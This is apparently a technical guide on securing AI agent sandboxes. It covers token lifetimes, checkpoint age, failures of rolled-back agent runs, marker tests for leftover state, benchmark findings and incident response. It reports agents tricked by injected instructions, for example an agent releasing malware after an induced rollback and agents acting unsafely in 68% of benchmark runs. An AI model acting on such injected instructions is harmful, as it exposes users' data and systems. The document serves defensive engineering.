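NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those that the current task needs. Ideally, these come from a broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists secrets exposed in plain text among four recurring failures that the company's security testers found over six months.

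The sandbox's lifetime and the token's validity together determine how long an intruder keeps access. If a sandbox lives for at most L and the intruder can request tokens until it ends, the last token expires no later than L + V after the sandbox started, where V is the token's validity:

| Maximum sandbox lifetime | Validity of the credential | Longest access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 days | About 90 days |
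| 10 minutes | 90 days | About 90 days |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |

Shortening the sandbox's life barely changes this total when the key lasts 90 days, but cuts it by two-thirds when tokens last 15 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the broker stops issuing tokens when the run ends, so the broker has to tie each request to a particular run. It also assumes that a token can't be used to create other credentials. An intruder who uses a 15-minute token to register a new key keeps access for as long as the new key works.

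A token that expires too soon can interrupt legitimate work, such as a 20-minute upload with a 15-minute token. The operator can make tokens last slightly longer than the longest routine operation and have the controller request a new one for each operation. It is better to give an unusually long operation its own longer-lived token than to extend the life of every token.

### Paused sandboxes and the last clean start

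Pausing a sandbox saves the user from setting up the environment again, but any program an intruder left running resumes with it. E2B takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory to pause a sandbox and about one second to resume it, much less than the three-minute setup in the coding example.

E2B lets a sandbox run continuously for up to 24 hours on its Pro plan and one hour on its Hobby plan, but pausing and resuming the sandbox resets this limit. A developer on the Pro plan who uses one sandbox for eight hours every working day and pauses it each evening will have run it for 160 hours after four weeks without reaching the limit. A malicious process planted on the first morning may have been active for nearly all of those hours.

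An operator should therefore count a sandbox's age from its last clean start, when it last started from a trusted template with only reviewed files. Suppose a sandbox starts cleanly at 9:00 on Monday, the agent installs a malicious package at 11:00, and the operator saves a checkpoint at 15:00. At 9:00 on Friday, the operator creates ten sandboxes from the checkpoint. The service treats all ten as new, but each contains the malicious package and is 96 hours old by this count. If the maximum age is eight hours, the controller should refuse to start them.

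If the operator counted only the hours the sandbox was running, the checkpoint would be six hours old and have two left. Running hours better measure how long malware has been able to act, but a limit on calendar time also restricts how outdated the software becomes. AWS's eight-hour limit for MicroVMs includes suspended time, which is safer. If a user returns after a month, the operator can still review the files and load them into a clean sandbox.

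A checkpoint should also record the number of runs since the last clean start. If one run in a thousand compromises the sandbox, a checkpoint saved after ten runs has about a 1% chance of being compromised. Making 64 copies doesn't change that chance, but if the checkpoint is compromised, so is every copy.

Removing a sandbox's saved memory ends an intruder's processes, but malware can remain on the disk. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes an option that saves only the files and restarts the sandbox from its disk. Daytona, another sandbox provider, clears memory whenever a sandbox stops, although pausing one of its virtual machines preserves it. In both cases, a startup command on the disk could launch the malware again.

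E2B has no setting to delete paused sandboxes after a number of days, so the operator has to run a regular job that deletes those past their maximum age. E2B snapshots also persist until someone deletes them, so the same job should cover them.

### When a restored run no longer matches its history

Checkpoints can cause a security failure even when they contain no intruder. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent system returns to an earlier state after an error. It argues that a restored run needs execution continuity, meaning that the files, decisions, assumptions and outside effects the agent relies on must fit together as they could have in an uninterrupted run.

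Their main example is an agent that has to remove malware from a repository before releasing it. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the repository and records that the scan passed. An error then interrupts the release, and the user restores the files from a checkpoint made before the clean-up. The malware is back, but the agent's conversation still contains the passing result, so the agent releases the infected files as safe. The scan and the checkpoint both worked correctly, but the scan result applies only to the files as they were before the restore.

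Wu and colleagues carried out this attack on Hermes with malicious instructions that led the agent into the error and recommended the rollback. A controller could prevent the mistake by storing a fingerprint of the scanned files with the scan result and checking the files against it just before the release. If they don't match, the agent has to scan again.

The researchers identify five ways in which continuity can fail. They tested for them on 347 recorded benchmark tasks, each run on five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions:

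| Failure | Example | Executions affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | An agent approves a deployment file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from an old template but keeps the approval, and the agent deploys an unchecked file. | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The conversation records that a repaired file passed its tests, but the restored file is from before the repair. | 28.2% |
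| The outside world has changed | An agent restores a list of employees and sends confidential documents to someone who has since left. | 11.4% |
| Repeating a step gives a different result | A randomly chosen set of tests finds a bug. After a rollback, another random set misses it, and the agent releases the software. | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets something it did outside the sandbox | An agent creates a cloud credential but fails before recording it. After a rollback it creates another, and the first stays active without anyone tracking it. | 2.3% |

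The percentages overlap because one execution can fail in several ways. For each execution, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery method. AI agents did the initial analysis, and the researchers then checked all the cases by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real.

The study counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome. That includes many ordinary errors, so the percentages don't measure the chance of a successful attack. But the researchers did use malicious instructions to turn 30 of the confirmed failures into attacks, and all 30 worked. The low figure for forgotten outside actions probably reflects the benchmarks, which mostly involve local files and databases. An agent that makes payments or sends messages has many more chances to fail this way.

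The results varied with what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the agent's progress but not its workspace, and left out something relevant in 86% and 95% of executions, respectively. Hermes and the coding agent Cline save the workspace but can restore it to a different point in time than the conversation, and produced inconsistent states in 69% and 72% of executions, respectively. E2B had neither failure in these tests because it saves a sandbox's files and memory together, but repeating a step still changed the result in half of its executions.

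E2B's method is therefore good for continuity but also preserves an intruder's processes. Saving only the files avoids that problem but makes it easier for the files and the conversation to get out of sync. If the controller runs outside the sandbox, even a complete copy of the sandbox may leave out the conversation. A reasonable solution is to save the reviewed files and the conversation at the same moment, give them a shared label and always restore them together into a clean sandbox. The controller then has to restart any services the agent needs.

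This doesn't help with changes in the outside world. In another attack, Cline returned to a point where it was about to add a forwarding rule to a test mailbox. The mail service had meanwhile switched to the user's real mailbox, and the rollback didn't switch it back, so Cline added the rule to the real mailbox. Before resuming, the controller should check again which account, mailbox or server each pending action will affect, and whether the user's permission still applies.

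Actions such as payments are harder to make safe. An agent that pays an invoice but fails before recording the payment may pay again after a rollback, while one that records the payment first and then fails may never pay. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows, deliberately causing a failure between the two steps. Errors occurred in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first.

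A better solution is for the controller to give each action a unique identifier before the first attempt and store that identifier outside the checkpoint. If the agent repeats the request after a rollback, the payment service recognises the identifier and doesn't pay twice. When a service doesn't support these identifiers, the controller should check whether the action has already happened before allowing another attempt.

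Short sandbox lifetimes make these precautions more important. A controller that replaces the sandbox after every tool call may restore files 60 times in one run, and each restoration could combine the current conversation with old files. Systems that rebuild a sandbox by replaying earlier actions, as DARS-Agent does, also need to skip payments, messages and other actions whose effects remain outside the sandbox.

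## Testing that a compromise ends, and responding when one is found

A compromise can survive in so many places that a design can seem sound and still miss one. An operator can check for this by planting harmless markers in a sandbox, ending the sandbox, and searching for the markers from later runs.

### The marker test

A marker is a random string that appears nowhere else. The tester puts a different one in each place where an intruder might leave something. What should survive depends on the design. For a service that gives every run a new sandbox and carries over only reviewed source code and approved memories, the survivals would count as follows:

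| Marker | Found by the same tenant's next run | Found by another tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A variable in an open Python interpreter | Fault | Fault |
| A background process that writes the time to a file | Fault | Fault |
| A file in the temporary folder | Fault | Fault |
| A comment in the project's source code | Intended, after review | Fault |
| A harmless line in the agent's settings file | Fault | Fault |
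| A dummy package in the shared cache | Fault | Fault |
| A note in agent memory | Intended, after approval | Fault |

If a sandbox lasts for a whole session, the first three markers may reach the next run in that session but not the next session.

The test has five steps:

1. Plant all the markers in one sandbox and read them back. Otherwise a marker that is missing later may never have been there. The cache is an exception, because an attempt to write to a read-only cache should fail.
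2. End the sandbox by one route.
3. Search every location from a new run for the same tenant, then from a run for a second test tenant.
4. Check on the host that the sandbox and its processes are gone, and look for saved disks and snapshots.
5. Repeat with the other routes.

The tests should cover a normal end, a crash, a timeout and a pause. The crash needs two tests, one that stops the sandbox abruptly and one that stops the controller, because a stopped controller can't issue the command to destroy a sandbox. The timeout test should keep sending requests so that only the maximum age can end the sandbox. After a pause, the variable and the background process should return for the same tenant, since pausing is meant to preserve them. The controller should refuse to resume a sandbox that is past its maximum age.

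Testing seven markers across five endings and two tenants involves 70 checks but only five marked sandboxes and ten searches, so a script can repeat the test after every change to the system.

A search from another tenant can miss a fault by chance. If a recycled pool has 50 sandboxes and the controller picks one at random, a single search has a 2% chance of reaching the marked one. The tester would need 149 searches for a 95% chance of finding it. Shrinking the test pool to one sandbox avoids this problem.

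Markers aren't designed to hide, so a pass shows only that the system removes ordinary residue. The tester can make the test somewhat harder by adding a background process that ignores ordinary termination signals. But the test could still miss hostile code that controls the kernel and survives.

### How AgentS4D ends its runs

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark, gives a detailed example of a careful teardown. The evaluators planted hostile instructions in 328 workplace tasks and ran each task with 20 combinations of agent program and model. The agents did something unsafe in 68% of the 6,560 runs, so the evaluators had good reason to distrust every used container.

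Each run gets a new container with its own workspace, session and folder for records. Some tasks start with planted memories, which the evaluator copies only into that run's container and removes during teardown. Before teardown, the evaluator exports a permitted set of records: the finished work, the trace of the agent's actions, summaries of changed state, and receipts from the test's mail, web and other services. A program on the host then uses these records to check the run.

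Engineers may keep a container for debugging, but the evaluators record this and never use the container for a later run. Most tasks have a time limit of 15 minutes, and five have a limit of an hour. The run's record also shows any override of the time limit.

The evaluators couldn't reach a safety verdict in 128 runs, in 97 of them because the workspace failed to export. That is only 1.5% of all runs, but an operator needs a rule for such cases. If teardown waits for a successful export, hostile code can keep the sandbox alive by making the export fail, but tearing down without one destroys the evidence. A reasonable rule is to allow a fixed time for the export, then cut off the sandbox's network access and hold it for an engineer until a set deadline.

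The containers also had open internet access, and tearing one down could not have recalled anything an agent had already sent out. Zhou and colleagues limited the possible harm by using only invented or controlled credentials and data.

### What to measure in operation

Between tests, an operator can watch five measures:

| Measure | What a bad reading suggests |
|---|---|
| Age of the oldest sandbox, counted from its last clean start | A failed deletion, a forgotten debugging sandbox or an exception that applies too widely |
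| Most runs served by one sandbox | Reuse beyond the limit |
| Number of sandboxes without an owner | The controller has lost track of them |
| Longest delay between the order to destroy a sandbox and its actual end | Overloaded hosts or deletions that fail silently |
| Share of requests that find the pool empty | Staff will soon be tempted to reuse sandboxes |

The operator has to compare the controller's records with a list taken directly from the hosts to find sandboxes without an owner, because the controller can't report a sandbox it has lost track of. The US standards agency NIST recommends automatically updated inventories of systems for a similar reason, and its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) includes finding unapproved systems among their uses. The delay in ending a sandbox should also be measured on the hosts, since a successful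 reply to a deletion request doesn't prove that the processes have ended.

Suppose a service starts 5,000 sandboxes a day, each meant to live for one hour, and one deletion in a thousand fails. The controller marks those sandboxes as destroyed, and they survive for a week before anyone notices:

| Measure | Every deletion works | One deletion in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime | 1 hour | 1 hour 10 minutes |
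| Oldest sandbox | 1 hour | 1 week |
| Sandboxes without an owner | 0 | 35 |

The average hardly changes, although about one in seven of the sandboxes on the hosts should no longer exist. An intruder in one of these can stay for a week instead of an hour. If the operator compares the two lists every hour and destroys any sandbox without an owner, a leftover sandbox lasts half an hour on average.

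Empty pools are an early sign of pressure to reuse sandboxes. In the earlier example, with five requests a second and a pool of 60, 0.2% of requests had to wait. If preparing a sandbox takes ten seconds instead of eight, about 9% have to wait, or 27 requests a minute.

### How the rules fail

Containers can keep running after an operator deletes their pod. If this happens, Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* recommends first deleting the whole workload, then removing the containers with a lower-level tool, and finally deleting the host's virtual machine if nothing else works. An operator can automate these steps. Kubernetes can also automatically replace a deleted pod, and the replacement will have the same vulnerability unless someone has fixed it.

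An engineer debugging a failed run might keep its sandbox, log in with a personal key, fix a setting and return the sandbox to the pool. The next user would then inherit anything the failed run left behind, and perhaps the engineer's key. The pool should therefore accept only sandboxes that the controller has just created from a template.

An exception made for one customer can end up applying to others. Suppose a customer needs a 20-hour test, and an engineer raises the maximum sandbox age in a setting that all customers share. Every sandbox can now live for 20 hours, and the limit may stay that high long after the test. An exception should apply to one named sandbox and expire on a set date.

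Reuse under load is harder to notice because it makes the service look healthier. If the pool runs empty during a busy hour, an operator may switch on reuse to shorten the waits. No error appears, so nobody has a reason to switch it off. Letting requests wait or refusing some is safer. If that is unacceptable, the controller can allow limited reuse within one tenant, but it should have no option for reuse between tenants. The marker test should also run under load, since a test at low load won't reveal reuse that begins only when the pool is empty.

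### Keeping evidence when sandboxes are short-lived

Quickly destroying a sandbox ends an intruder's processes but also removes evidence of what the intruder did. In 2022, Cado Security described the first publicly known malware built for AWS Lambda, a program that mined cryptocurrency. *AWS Serverless Vulnerability Identified For First Time* (Curry, 2022) reports that it was unclear how the attacker had run it there. Cado researcher Matt Muir said that Lambda's short-lived functions can make a compromise difficult to detect and investigate.

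One solution is to save the state of a container while it runs. *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction* (Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the digital-forensics conference DFRWS, describes a system that takes snapshots every few seconds. Each snapshot includes the container's processes, changed files, network connections and any memory that has changed since the previous one. It also contains a fingerprint of the previous snapshot, so investigators can detect later tampering. In one test, 19 snapshots over 43 seconds captured malicious code that ran only in memory and left no trace in the container's files or logs.

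The researchers measured the cost on two programs:

| Program | Pause per snapshot | Storage per hour, with a snapshot every 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Small web application | 0.24 seconds | 663 MB |
| NGINX web server | 1.19 seconds | 18 GB |

The paper calls the performance overhead minimal, but at this rate the web server would be paused more than a quarter of the time. Frequent snapshots are therefore better suited to a sandbox that has already triggered an alert. A full snapshot of the web server took up 217 MB, so saving even one before destroying each of 5,000 sandboxes a day would produce about 1.1 TB of data daily.

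Snapshots also have limits as evidence. Stoyanov and colleagues note that an intruder could act between two snapshots, and that the snapshots are untrustworthy if the host's kernel is compromised. Snapshots can contain passwords, access tokens and unrelated users' data, so they need restricted access and, like other saved images, a deletion date.

This method can't help if the container is gone before anyone takes a snapshot, so the operator needs logs outside the sandbox for every run. The controller already receives each tool call and its output, and it can write both to a log that the sandbox can't change. In the litellm example, that log would show the installation but not the background process, so the host should also record new processes and outgoing connections. Both logs have to be written during the run, because a crash or failed export could destroy a log that the controller copies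 out only at the end.

A log of finished work isn't enough to show whether a run was safe. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task. By the benchmark's automatic classification, 18% of the unsafe runs showed no sign of the problem in the agent's output.

An operator with good logs can destroy ordinary sandboxes on schedule and keep only the suspicious ones for investigation. But Google Cloud says that deleting a workload can make sense when stopping an attack immediately matters more than keeping the service running or analysing the evidence.

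### The order of response

If there is time to investigate, the operator can respond in this order:

1. Isolate the sandbox from the network. The controller stops sending it work, and the operator blocks all its connections. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* warns that a network rule for one container may fail if the intruder has reached the host. In that case the operator has to isolate the whole host, which affects every container on it.
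2. Preserve the evidence. The operator suspends the idle timeout, the maximum age and any automatic repair that would replace the host, then pauses the sandbox and saves its memory and disk. A label tells other administrators to leave it alone. The hold needs a deadline, such as 24 hours, so that the sandbox doesn't become another forgotten one.
3. Revoke every credential the sandbox could reach, and any new ones that an intruder could have created with them.
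4. Destroy the sandbox and confirm on the host that it has gone.
5. Check everything the sandbox saved, including workspaces, memories, packages and checkpoints. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends recovering from trusted versions and testing them before returning the system to service in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).
6. Replace the host if its kernel is in doubt. Google Cloud suggests moving other workloads off a host that contains a compromised container. If the kernel itself may be compromised, the operator should restart those workloads from clean templates and not copy their memory across.
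7. Trace every run the sandbox served, and every later run that loaded something it saved.

Official advice differs on the order of the first three steps. AWS's guide puts isolation and revocation before collecting evidence, while a post on the AWS Security Blog describes collecting memory, disks and logs before isolating anything. Collecting evidence first captures the intruder's open connections and is less likely to alert the intruder, who might then delete data. But it gives the intruder more time to send data out, so isolating first is usually better for an agent's sandbox. If saving the evidence takes more than a few seconds, the operator should revoke the credentials at the same time, because a stolen key works from any machine. For evidence that may be needed in court, NIST's *Incident Response* lists official guides to cloud forensics and evidence preservation.

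Tracing a compromise can involve many more runs than the one that caused the alert. Suppose the alert comes during the eighth run in a reused sandbox. The compromise could have begun in any of the eight, so all of them are suspect until investigators can use the logs to rule some out. If six runs elsewhere loaded workspaces saved from that sandbox, 14 runs are suspect. AWS advises treating every container that uses a malicious image as compromised, so a malicious template would add every run that started from it.

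To find these runs quickly, the operator needs a record of each run's sandbox, host, template, package versions and durable state. For instance, Zhou and colleagues report that one component of their benchmark used litellm 1.82.6. The malicious releases were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so the version number alone rules out that component's exposure.
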